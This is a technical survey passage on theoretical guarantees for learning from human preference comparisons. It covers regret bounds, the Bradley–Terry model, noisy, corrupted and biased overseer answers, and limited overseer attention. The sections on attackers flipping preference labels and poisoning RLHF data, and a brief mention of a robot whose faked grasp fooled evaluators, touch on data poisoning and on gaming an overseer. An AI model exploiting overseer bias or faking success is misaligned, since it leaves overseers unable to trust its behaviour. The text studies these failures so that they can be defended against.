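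Suppose a shop sells apples and pears at fixed prices but shows only the total for each basket. A customer who knows the totals for two baskets with different proportions of apples and pears can work out the price of any other basket. With d kinds of fruit, d suitable baskets are enough. Similarly, if a preference function is a weighted sum of d known features, its Eluder dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of trajectories.

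The number of candidates is a poor guide to how many tries a learner needs to find the right one. For example, a function might equal 1 for one unknown input out of 1,000 and 0 for the rest, which gives 1,000 candidate functions. If each yes-or-no answer halved the list, ten answers would be enough to identify the function. But trying an input usually eliminates just one candidate, so the learner may need 999 tries.

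Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after K rounds is at most

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d_{\mathbb P}\,H K\log(\mathcal N_{\mathbb P}/\delta)}+\sqrt{d_{\mathbb T}\,K\log(\mathcal N_{\mathbb T}/\delta)}\Big).$$

The first term comes from learning the transitions and the second from learning the preferences. d_ℙ and d_𝕋 are the two Eluder dimensions. The covering numbers 𝒩_ℙ and 𝒩_𝕋 count how many functions are needed to approximate every candidate closely, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. The average regret per round falls as 1/√K, so an average of ε requires on the order of 1/ε² rounds, as with a single pair of policies.

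When both the transitions and the preferences are weighted sums of known features, the bound simplifies to d_ℙ√(HK) + d_𝕋√K, where d_ℙ and d_𝕋 are now the numbers of features. Chen and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least about d_ℙ√K + d_𝕋√K on some problem of this kind. They first prove this lower bound for a task in which the overseer marks each run as a pass or a fail. Any algorithm that learns from comparisons can also solve this task if a run that passes counts as beating one that fails, and a coin toss picks the winner when both runs get the same mark. Learning from comparisons therefore can't be easier than learning from marks, so the lower bound applies to it too.

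The two bounds differ by a factor of √H in the transition term, so the gap grows with the length of a run. With 100 steps, the upper bound on regret is ten times the lower bound, so reaching a given average regret could take up to a hundred times as many rounds as the lower bound implies. Chen and colleagues suspect that a finer analysis could lower their upper bound.

The analysis also covers rounds in which the learner runs n policies and the overseer compares every pair of runs. For the same total number of runs, the preference term falls by a factor of √n, while the transition term stays the same. But this doesn't save the overseer any work. Ten runs give 45 comparisons if every pair is compared and only five if the runs come in separate pairs, and the gain is about what one would expect from nine times as many answers. The method therefore helps when runs are hard to get and answers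 are easy to get.

A single ranking of all n runs might save the overseer time. Wang and colleagues show that, under a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, ranking K items can reduce the number of questions by a factor of up to K. They doubt this would hold in practice, because the model implies that if a list contained several copies of X and several of Y, the overseer would judge each X against a different Y independently.

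### The cost of computation

These bounds count runs and answers but not computing time. Preference-based optimistic planning has to check every policy against every other, including policies that use the whole history of a run. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, a run can produce about 26 million histories, and a policy can choose any of the 4 actions after each one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm cannot run efficiently.

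Later work makes the computation easier in special cases. If the overseer judges only the final state of a run, Wang and colleagues can find a most preferred policy by having two learners play against each other, each in its own copy of the environment. After every round, the overseer compares the two final states, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The learners are standard algorithms for rewards that an opponent controls. For small state spaces, they are fast and the number of comparisons grows as S²AH³/ε².

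In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) use random guesses instead of confidence sets. They start from earlier comparisons and calculate how plausible each possible reward and transition rule is. In each round they draw two guesses at random, in proportion to their plausibility, find the best policy for each, and ask the overseer to compare one run from each policy. The expected shortfall of the final policy falls as 1/√K, which again means 1/ε² comparisons. The exact plausibilities are hard to calculate, so the practical version approximates them, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation.

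For systems such as chatbots, which give a single response to each prompt, the learner may not need to seek out uncertainty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee for an algorithm that follows its current best estimate. This algorithm doesn't calculate uncertainty bonuses, which is often the step that takes the most computation.

### Reducing the overseer's share of the work

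Every round of learning in Chen and colleagues' algorithm includes a question to the overseer. But much of the learning is about the environment, such as how a robot's joints move, which the robot can find out without anyone watching.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) separate the two tasks in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm first explores the environment to learn the transitions, then chooses pairs of policies that differ in ways the earlier pairs don't. For instance, if the pairs so far differ only in speed, the next pair might differ in how much energy the robot uses. The algorithm runs all these policies before asking the overseer for any comparisons. It then fits a Bradley–Terry score to the overseer's answers and finds the policy that scores highest.

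Zhan and colleagues compare their result with Pacchiano and colleagues' for a small state space and a score with d features. Leaving out some factors that the two bounds share, the number of comparisons is

$$\underbrace{\frac{S^2A\,d+\kappa^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}}_{\text{Pacchiano and colleagues}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\epsilon^2}}_{\text{Zhan and colleagues}}.$$

Here ε is the shortfall in expected score, and κ is a constant that depends on the range of the scores. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 features, S²Ad is 200 million, while κ²d² is about 10,000 if scores differ by at most 1. Both algorithms need the same total number of runs, but the number of questions now depends only on the complexity of the reward. The full bound also contains a factor of H⁵, so it is much larger for long runs.

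Asking all the questions at once also has practical advantages. Many people can answer in parallel, nobody has to wait for the next training step, and developers can reuse the same runs to learn a different reward. However, the algorithm explores without information about the overseer's preferences, so it may use many runs on behaviour the overseer would have rejected immediately, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a trial with patients.

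Wang and colleagues object that exploring well enough to learn any possible reward can be harder than learning to do one task. They instead place an interface between the overseer and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which requests a reward for each trajectory τ. The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions and checks whether they nearly agree on how much better τ is than a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, it returns that value without querying the overseer. Otherwise, the overseer compares τ with the reference several times, and the interface converts the win rate into a score and discards the candidates that don't fit the new result.

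The learner needs exactly as many runs as it would with a real reward, provided that it tolerates small errors in the reward. The number of questions is at most about

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g(\epsilon)^2},$$

where d_R is the Eluder dimension of the candidate rewards, g(ε) is the error that the learner tolerates, and α is the lowest slope of the function that turns score differences into probabilities. For many algorithms g(ε) is proportional to ε, which gives the familiar 1/ε².

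The saving depends on the reward being simpler than the environment. If every combination of state and action has its own unrelated reward, and the overseer compares single steps, the bounds are H³SA/ε² runs and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) questions. The bound on questions is larger whenever there are more state-action combinations than steps in a run. The proof treats repeated answers about the same two trajectories as independent. Someone who is asked the same question ten times would probably repeat their first answer, so the repeated questions would have to go to different people.

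*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different approach. It studies learners that receive a single reward at the end of each run, and shows that a small change to the algorithm gives the same guarantee for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

### Why near-certain answers reveal little

The constant κ in Zhan and colleagues' bound can be enormous, because under the Bradley–Terry model all large score differences produce nearly the same answers. The overseer picks the worse trajectory about 12 times in 100,000 when the scores differ by 9 points, and about 5 times in 100,000 when they differ by 10. Telling these two differences apart takes a very large number of answers, because the overseer nearly always picks the better trajectory in both cases.

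The number of answers needed to measure a score difference Δ to a given precision is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta)}=e^{\Delta}+2+e^{-\Delta},$$

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. This equals 4 when Δ is 0 and about 22,000 when Δ is 10. The constant κ is its largest value over all the pairs that the overseer might have to compare, so it grows exponentially with the range of scores.

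Older analyses used this worst case for every comparison. For *preference-based bandits*, problems in which the learner picks two options and asks which is better, several algorithms had a regret bound of about κd√T after T rounds. Because regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a factor of κ in the regret multiplies the number of questions needed by κ². When κ is 22,000, κ² is nearly 500 million. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes that this problem is realistic for language models, where one response is often clearly better than another. The paper presents the first algorithm that avoids the exponential factor, which researchers had suggested might be unavoidable.

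A learner can avoid the factor because it doesn't need to measure large differences precisely. If an option is clearly bad, it doesn't matter whether it is 9 or 10 points worse than the best one. Only the differences between the leading options matter, and these are small, so the overseer's answers are informative.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, turn this into a theorem for general reward functions. In each round their algorithm, GINOP, picks the two options x and x′ that maximise

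$$\hat f(x)+\hat f(x')+\omega(x,x').$$

The first two terms are the estimated scores, so the algorithm favours good options. The last term is the largest difference between plausible reward functions in the reward gap they assign to x and x′. It is zero when the two options are the same, so it pushes the algorithm towards informative comparisons. The analysis uses a new version of the Eluder dimension that gives less weight to errors where the logistic curve is flat.

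When scores are weighted sums of d features, the regret is at most about

$$2d\sqrt{T}+\kappa d^3,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term has no κ because it depends on the slope where the best option meets itself. The score difference there is 0 and the logistic curve is at its steepest. This term also matches a known lower bound. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward.

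That conclusion holds only after a very large number of rounds. If scores lie between −5 and 5 and there are 10 features, the second term is about 22 million. Each round can add at most 10 points of regret, so the total couldn't exceed 22 million in the first 2.2 million rounds however badly the algorithm did. The first term overtakes the second only after about a trillion rounds. In simulations of 2,000 rounds with 30 options, the algorithm did much better than these figures suggest, matching or beating all the earlier methods tested. The theorem also covers only single choices, without states or transitions, and the paper leaves open how to compute the algorithm's choices efficiently for general reward functions.

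Another remedy is to ask about smaller differences. If each step of a run can earn up to 1 point, two ten-step runs can differ by up to 10 points. Zhan and colleagues consider an overseer who compares two actions in the same situation, assuming that the system acts as well as possible afterwards. A good policy can often recover from one poor action, so the difference is usually much smaller, and the exponential factor depends only on it. However, the overseer now has to predict how each action would turn out, which may be harder than judging two finished runs.

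### When the link function is unknown

Most of these methods convert win rates into scores. This requires knowing the *link function*, which turns a score difference into a win probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, it is the logistic function. Wang and colleagues prove that if the link function is unknown, comparisons of single runs may not be enough to identify the policy with the highest expected score, even when there are only two possible link functions. The same problem arises if the overseer always picks the better run.

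Suppose such an overseer prefers outcome Z to Y and Y to X. One policy always produces Y, and a second produces X or Z with equal probability. If the scores of X, Y and Z are 0, 1 and 10, the second policy has the higher expected score. If they are 0, 9 and 10, the first does. The overseer gives the same answers in both cases, so no number of comparisons can show which policy has the higher expected score. The most preferred policy doesn't have this problem because its definition uses only win rates, and here the two policies tie. Chen and colleagues' algorithm therefore needs no link function, only a suitable set of candidate preference functions.

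A learner that wants the highest expected score can get more information by asking the overseer to compare batches of runs instead of single runs. In the earlier example, a policy that earns 40 points 40% of the time and otherwise nothing loses most single-run comparisons with a policy that always earns 4. But if the overseer sees ten runs of each and picks the batch with the higher average, the first policy wins about 95% of the time.

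Zhang and colleagues build an algorithm on batch comparisons that never estimates a reward. It starts with the last step of a run and compares actions in each state until one of them reliably beats the others, then moves back one step and repeats the process. The number of runs it needs is proportional to

$$\frac{H^3MSA^3}{(\bar\Delta\,p)^2},$$

where M is the batch size, Δ̄ is the smallest margin over 50% by which a best action wins, and p is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the least accessible state. The algorithm therefore finishes sooner when the best actions are obvious. It assumes that the overseer always identifies the batch with the higher average.

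Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, allow the evaluator's answers to be random. They assume only some smoothness conditions and that a batch with a higher average reward is more likely to win. Their algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and collects N pairs of batches from the old and new policies, with D runs in each batch. For each pair, an evaluator says which batch is better. If the new policy wins the majority vote, the algorithm takes a step in that direction, and if it loses, a step in the opposite direction. The algorithm can find a direction that improves the policy without knowing how much better the winner is.

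After T steps, the remaining slope of the expected score is at most about

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}}+\frac{1}{N^{1/4}}+\frac{\sqrt H}{D^{1/4}}\right),$$

where d is the number of parameters. The price of not knowing the link function is high. To halve the error, the algorithm needs 4 times as many steps and 16 times as many votes per step, so 64 times as many answers in total. Each batch must also be 16 times larger, although Zhang and Ying themselves doubt that people can judge the average quality of large batches. With small batches, evaluators can't tell similar policies apart, and the last term doesn't shrink however long training continues. Finally, a slope of zero means only that no small change would help. There may be a much better policy elsewhere.

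### Which pairs the overseer compares

Developers of language models often train on comparisons that someone else has collected, so they have little control over which questions the overseer answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties of such data that determine how well a fitted score ranks new responses.

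The first is the *margin*, the difference between the true scores of two responses. A fitted score ranks the responses correctly as long as its error is smaller than the margin, so a large margin leaves room for error. The second is *connectivity*, which measures how well the comparisons cover the differences that will matter later. Suppose the overseer compares short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones. Two scoring functions could then agree on every comparison in the data and still disagree about whether a short answer beats a long one. Formally, connectivity is the smallest value, over all pairs of candidate functions f and g, of

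$$\frac{\text{average of }\big[(f(y)-f(y'))-(g(y)-g(y'))\big]^2\text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of }f-g\text{ over the responses used for testing}}.$$

If connectivity is close to zero, some disagreement that affects the test barely shows in the data. The bound on the squared error of the fitted score differences is inversely proportional to connectivity.

In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues stretched the scores to widen the smallest margins without changing the ranking. This made the ranking easier to learn, especially with few comparisons. In another experiment, choosing rejected responses that were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. Improving connectivity helped only when the margins were wide enough.

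They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Another reward model, not a person, supplied the correct answers for the test.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
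| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have wider margins than SHP but lower connectivity, and they produced less accurate models. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the two datasets' focus on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general requests. However, the comparison includes only four datasets, and the pattern isn't perfect, since PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but produced a slightly more accurate model than HH-RLHF. The UltraFeedback model also had an advantage because it was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on.

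When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the choice of pairs changes the score that the fit approaches. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this score is the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the overseer's preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the model was correct and by 6.6 points when it wasn't. More data would reduce the first error towards zero, but the second would level off. The model may be wrong if people created the preferred responses by editing the rejected ones. It is guaranteed to fit when the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, and editing breaks that condition.

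### What the guarantees promise

When their assumptions hold, Chen and colleagues' algorithm converges to the policy that wins under the overseer's answers, and the Bradley–Terry methods converge to the policy with the highest underlying score, where these scores determine the probabilities of the overseer's answers. Both guarantees hold even when the overseer's preferences are mistaken. If the evaluators of OpenAI's grasping robot had preferred the faked grasp 55% of the time, about 740 comparisons would have been enough to establish that preference.

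## Theory of noisy, corrupted and systematically wrong answers

Overseers sometimes press the wrong button or mix up left and right. The simplest model of such slips gives every answer the same probability η of coming out reversed, whatever the pair. Let p be the probability that the overseer means to choose the first trajectory. The recorded answer favours that trajectory if the overseer meant to choose it and didn't slip, or meant to choose the other and did:

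$$p'=(1-\eta)\,p+\eta\,(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2\eta)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

If a fraction η of answers is reversed at random, the win rate's margin over ½ is multiplied by 1 − 2η. The number of comparisons needed grows as the inverse square of the margin, so it is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η)². If one answer in five is reversed, a true win rate of 55% is recorded as 53%, and distinguishing it from 50% takes about 2,050 comparisons instead of 740, or 2.8 times as many. If two in five are reversed, the recorded rate is 51% and the factor is 25, which means over 18,000 comparisons. If half are reversed, the answers carry no information about the true preference. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, which makes η 5% and adds only 23% to the number of comparisons.

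Slips at a rate below one half never move a win rate across 50%, so they don't change which policy is most preferred, but they do distort fitted scores. Suppose the overseer compares two responses, worth 1 and 5 points, with a reference response worth 0. Without slips, the two responses win 73% and 99.3% of the time. With a slip rate of η = 20%, they win 64% and 80% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives them scores of 0.57 and 1.36, so the larger score shrinks much more than the smaller one. A policy that produces the 5-point response 30% of the time and the reference otherwise has a true expected score of 1.5, which is better than always producing the 1-point response. Under the fitted scores, the first policy's expected score is 0.41 and the second's is 0.57, so a learner that maximises expected score picks the wrong policy, and more data doesn't correct the error.

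A learner that knows η can undo the distortion. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual loss L for each comparison with

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-\eta)\,L(\text{answer as recorded})-\eta\,L(\text{answer reversed})}{1-2\eta}.$$

With η = 20%, the weights are 4/3 and −1/3. Four times in five the recorded answer is the intended one, and once in five it is the reverse. Averaged over these cases, the loss for the wrong answer cancels and the loss for the intended answer remains with a weight of exactly 1. A popular alternative, label smoothing, adds the two losses instead of subtracting them, which leaves a bias. For policies with d adjustable parameters and data that cover the features well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error after n comparisons is at most about

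$$\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

so keeping the error constant again takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons.

The correction requires the right η, which a developer can't infer from a pair's win rate alone. A recorded rate of 60% could come from a true rate of 60% with no slips or from a true rate of 75% with 30% slips. A developer who assumes 30% when the true figure is 20% overestimates every win rate's distance from 50% by half, so a 73% preference looks like 85%. One way to estimate η is to mix in pairs with an obvious answer and count how often the overseer gets them wrong, provided that slips are equally common on difficult pairs.

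In one application, privacy protection, the developer does know η. A survey can reverse each answer with probability η before storing it, so that no single record reveals what anyone thinks. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that learning from these answers is mathematically the same problem as learning from randomly wrong ones. For DPO in the general case, the paper improves the rate at which the error shrinks with n, from $n^{-1/4}$ to $n^{-1/2}$. The factor 1/(1 − 2η) also matches a known lower bound, so no method can avoid it.

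### A small number of badly placed errors

Random slips are relatively mild because they are equally likely on every pair. A few errors on particular pairs can do more harm, especially if the learner treats every answer as correct. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with such a learner, which keeps a set of candidate reward functions and discards every candidate that is inconsistent with an answer. If the overseer is always right, this is very efficient because the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the share of comparisons that the learned reward predicts wrongly. But a single false answer permanently eliminates the true reward function.

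Xie and colleagues therefore collect answers in batches and assume a maximum number of false answers per batch. If the learner allows for two false answers in a batch of ten, it keeps every candidate reward that agrees with at least eight. The method works without identifying which answers are false. However, the developer has to choose the maximum, and a batch that exceeds it can still eliminate the true reward.

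Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead give each comparison its own error term. In their method, R³M, the probability of the recorded answer to comparison i is

$$\sigma\big(r(y_c)-r(y_r)+e_i\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The method fits the scores and the error terms together and charges a penalty of λ|e_i| for each error term, which keeps most of them at exactly zero. If the reward model finds an answer very implausible, the error term absorbs part of the conflict. In an ordinary fit, for example, a chosen response that scores 4 points below the rejected one pulls on the scores with 98% of the maximum force. With λ = 0.5, R³M limits the pull to 50%.

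Their theorem covers a finite number of states S and actions A, with single-step runs and error terms of limited size. If s of the n answers carry an error term, the average squared error of the fitted score differences is at most a constant times

$$\frac{s+SA}{n}.$$

The error therefore goes to zero only if the number of wrong answers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. A rise from 100 wrong answers in 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 in a million would fit this pattern, but a steady 1% of wrong answers would not. If s is no larger than SA, the error shrinks as fast as it would with clean data.

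The theorem is weaker support for R³M than it first appears. It sets the penalty so high, at λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the fit over n comparisons, that raising any error term always adds more penalty than it improves the fit. All the error terms are therefore zero, and the result is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The theorem shows how many scattered errors ordinary fitting can tolerate. R³M's advantage has to come from the weaker penalties its algorithm uses in practice, and the evidence for that advantage is experimental.

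A similar condition holds when the learner chooses its own trial runs. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary reverse up to C answers over K rounds. Their learner is cautious and tries to improve the average of its worst outcomes, say the worst 10%. If q is that share, the regret is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac Kq}+\frac Cq,$$

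apart from logarithms and smaller terms. The corruption adds to the regret and doesn't multiply it, so the regret per round still goes to zero if C grows more slowly than K. Caution makes corruption more expensive, since at q = 10% each reversed answer counts ten times as much as at q = 1. The result assumes that the learner already knows the transitions.

### A fixed share of corrupted answers

Now suppose an attacker controls a fixed share α of the answers. If the overseer prefers policy A to policy B 55% of the time, an attacker with 10% of the answers can lower the recorded rate to 45% by changing only answers that favour A. Random slips at the same 10% rate would lower it only to 54%. An attacker can hide any margin smaller than α, and collecting more answers doesn't help because the number the attacker controls grows in proportion.

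When there are many features, the damage also depends on which ones the comparisons cover. Suppose a robot's trajectories differ in speed and energy use, but only 1% of the comparisons involve a difference in energy. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can then decide everything the system learns about energy.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2024) works out how the loss depends on coverage. An attacker may alter both the answers and the trajectories in a share α of a fixed dataset. Rewards and transitions are weighted sums of d known features. The learner fits the scores, drops the share α of comparisons that fit worst, refits, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Where coverage is incomplete, it then looks for a policy that does well under even the least favourable of the reward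 functions that remain plausible.

| What the comparisons cover | Growth of the shortfall with α | Cut in α that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction in the space of features | almost α | to about a half |
| The directions in which the target policy differs from a reference policy | α^(1/4) | to a sixteenth |
| The same, and the target policy's average features lie in well-covered directions | √α | to a quarter |

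These are upper bounds that omit large factors, such as H³ in the first row and H²d^(3/2) in the third, and they assume enough data for corruption to be the main source of error. The fourth root in the second row is partly an artefact of the method. That row's algorithm calls an existing robust learner that returns only how much reward a policy can earn, so the algorithm has to estimate slopes by trying many slightly different reward functions. For the third row, Mandal and colleagues built a learner that also returns the slope, which improves the rate and needs far fewer calls.

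If the attacker can change only the answers, the rates improve. For single-step problems such as a chatbot's, Zhou and colleagues obtain √α under the condition in the second row and α with full coverage. With incomplete coverage, their shortfall is proportional to

$$\frac1\gamma\left(\sqrt\alpha+\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{\frac dn}\right),$$

where α is the corrupted share, η the rate of random flips and γ the lowest slope of the logistic curve over the range of scores. More data shrinks only the second term. If α is 1% and there are no random flips, the two terms are equal at n = 100d. With 20 features, that is 2,000 comparisons, and beyond this point further data gains less and less. The factor 1/γ is the constant κ from Zhan and colleagues' bound, which grows exponentially with the range of scores. Zhou and colleagues report that an error in the original proof of Mandal and colleagues had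 hidden this factor. In the 2026 version, the bound for full coverage contains an exponential factor too.

The formula applies when the corruption happens before the random flips. If the attacker acts afterwards, the first term is also multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η), which is 1.7 at η = 20% and 5 at η = 40%. The correction for random flips restores the lost margin by scaling up every answer, including the attacker's, so it makes the learner more vulnerable to deliberate error.

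*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several systems, each with its own reward. The rates are nearly α when the data cover everything and √α when they cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by a single system.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO with a simple class of policies, for which reversing an answer changes its contribution to the gradient by a fixed amount that depends only on how much the two responses differ. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage reversing each answer could do. If an attacker can reverse at most K answers, the method removes the K pairs whose reversal could do the most damage, without trying to work out which answers are false.

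Trimming also discards honest information, and the guarantee reflects this loss. The simplest version of the bound adds two terms to the most damage that K reversals could do to an ordinary fit, so it is never better than the corresponding bound without trimming. Trimming helps if the removed pairs matter little. Yang and colleagues found it most useful when the attack concentrated on high-impact pairs.

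### Sources that are persistently off

Errors don't need an attacker to be persistent. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that receives answers from M sources in each of K rounds. An ideal overseer would choose the learner's run over a reference run with a certain probability, and each source's probability may be off by some amount. The total of these deviations for any one source is at most ω. Shi and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret, apart from constants and logarithms, is at most

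$$\sqrt{\frac KM}+\omega,$$

and prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than the larger of the two terms.

With 10,000 rounds and sources whose probabilities are off by 5 percentage points on average, ω is 500. Going from one source to 25 reduces the first term from 100 to 20, but the second stays at 500. Extra sources average out the random part of the answers, but in the worst case their systematic errors are all in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them.

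Treating the answers as unbiased can be much worse. A standard algorithm that does so may have a regret of about ω√K, which for ω = 10 is 1,000 instead of 10. It narrows its confidence set as if all error were random, and soon excludes the truth. It then keeps choosing policies that look good only because of the bias. Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving less weight to comparisons that the learner is still very uncertain about.

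If ω grows in proportion to K, no algorithm can guarantee that regret per round goes to zero. An overseer who consistently prefers a confident tone adds to ω every time a confident response comes up, so the guarantee does not cover this kind of preference.

### Two worlds with the same answers

A small example shows why no algorithm can help here. In one world, response X is better than response Y, and the overseer picks X 70% of the time. In another world, Y is better, but X sounds more confident, and the overseer again picks X 70% of the time. Suppose the overseer answers n times and picks X in k of them. The probability of any particular sequence of this kind is

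$$0.7^{k}\cdot 0.3^{\,n-k}$$

in both worlds. The answers are therefore no evidence for either one. A person who gave the second world a 30% chance beforehand should still give it 30% afterwards, whether n is ten or ten million.

This holds for every learning rule that uses only the answers, because such a rule must recommend X with the same probability q in both worlds. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the rule is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than ignoring the answers and tossing a coin. A rule that follows the majority will almost certainly recommend X, which is right in the first world and wrong in the second.

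In terms of scores, the overseer's answers depend only on the sum of X's true advantage and the overseer's bias towards X. A 70% win rate means this sum equals the log odds, ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. In the first world, X may be 0.85 points better and the overseer unbiased. In the second, X may be 0.5 points worse and the overseer biased by 1.35 points in X's favour.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a similar result about a person who learns by trial and error which of several options gives the most reward. Suppose an option gives a reward 60% of the time, but the person overlooks one reward in three. They remember a rate of 40% and act just as someone who notices every reward would if the true rate were 40%. An observer who sees only their actions can't tell these two cases apart.

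A developer needs a different kind of data to tell the two worlds apart. They could rewrite a response in a more confident tone without changing its content and ask the overseer to compare the two versions. An unbiased overseer would pick each version half the time, while one with a bias of 1.35 would pick the confident version 79% of the time. This test assumes that a confident tone doesn't itself make a response better, which is a judgement about values. The developer could also measure how far tone sways the overseer on questions whose answers the developer can check, such as arithmetic problems. They would then have to assume that the bias is equally strong on questions that nobody can check.

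Asking people with different tastes may also show that some of them are wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

### An overseer with limited attention

Some mistakes come from a lack of time or effort. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models an overseer who could judge every pair correctly after enough thought but who rarely gives it that much thought. For each pair, let Δ be the difference between the scores that the overseer would give after considering everything relevant. The probability of choosing the first response is then

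$$\sigma(\beta\Delta+b).$$

The attention multiplier β is zero or positive and measures how strongly the difference affects the overseer's answer. (The penalty for drifting from the starting model has the same symbol but is unrelated.) The default b, which Xing writes as η, covers influences unrelated to Δ, such as the order of the responses or an attractive format. Both β and b can vary from pair to pair. The second of the two worlds above fits this model, with a negative Δ and a default large enough to outweigh it.

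The formula comes from the economic theory of *rational inattention*, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of the effort it takes. The parameter β is one divided by that cost. Xing states that the theory motivates the formula but doesn't prove that overseers behave this way.

In this model, a nearly even split can have two causes. If the overseer picks one response 52% of the time, the log odds are 0.08. The responses may be *close*, with Δ = 0.08 and full attention (β = 1), like two almost equally good restaurant suggestions. Or the difference may be *hidden*, with Δ = 4 and β = 0.02, like two long proofs, one of which has a subtle gap. In both cases, a Bradley–Terry fit assigns nearly equal values to the two responses. Hidden differences matter more for safety because a response can look fluent and helpful and still contain a serious flaw. If the overseer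 can't see the relevant events at all, β is zero.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Suppose first that there are no defaults. If β is the same for every pair, a Bradley–Terry fit works well, since the fitted scores are the true ones multiplied by β. If β varies between pairs, there may be no set of scores that reproduces the answers.

Xing gives an exact test. Write ℓ(i, j) for the log odds that the overseer chooses i over j. Scores that reproduce every win rate exist if and only if the log odds around every cycle of comparisons add up to zero. For three responses, this means

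$$\ell(A,B)+\ell(B,C)+\ell(C,A)=0.$$

If each ℓ is a difference between two scores, every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus in the sum around a cycle, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, we can give one response a score of 0 and define the score of any other by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons between them, since every chain gives the same score.

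In Xing's main example, responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention β | Log odds | Win rate if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But the cycle adds up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores fit exactly, and the learner has to compromise. Suppose it has equal numbers of comparisons of each pair. Set C's score to 0 and call the other two x and y. For small ε the logistic curve is almost straight, and the Bradley–Terry fit minimises

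$$(x-y-\varepsilon)^2+(x-\varepsilon)^2+(y-5\varepsilon)^2.$$

Setting the slopes to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so x = (8/3)ε for A and y = (10/3)ε for B. The fit therefore ranks B above A, even though A is better and wins both of its comparisons. More data from the same pairs would only reduce the uncertainty in this ranking.

The reversal occurs because the overseer detects B's advantage over C much more reliably than A's larger advantage over C. As in the vote on gentle, vague and blunt replies, the fit ranks the options by average win rate, which at ε = 0.4 is 64% for B and 60% for A. The reversal disappears when ε exceeds about 0.63, where A wins 65% of its comparisons, or if the developer leaves out C.

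Nash learning would choose A, the Condorcet winner. It provides this protection only while the majorities are right, and a strong enough default can make them wrong.

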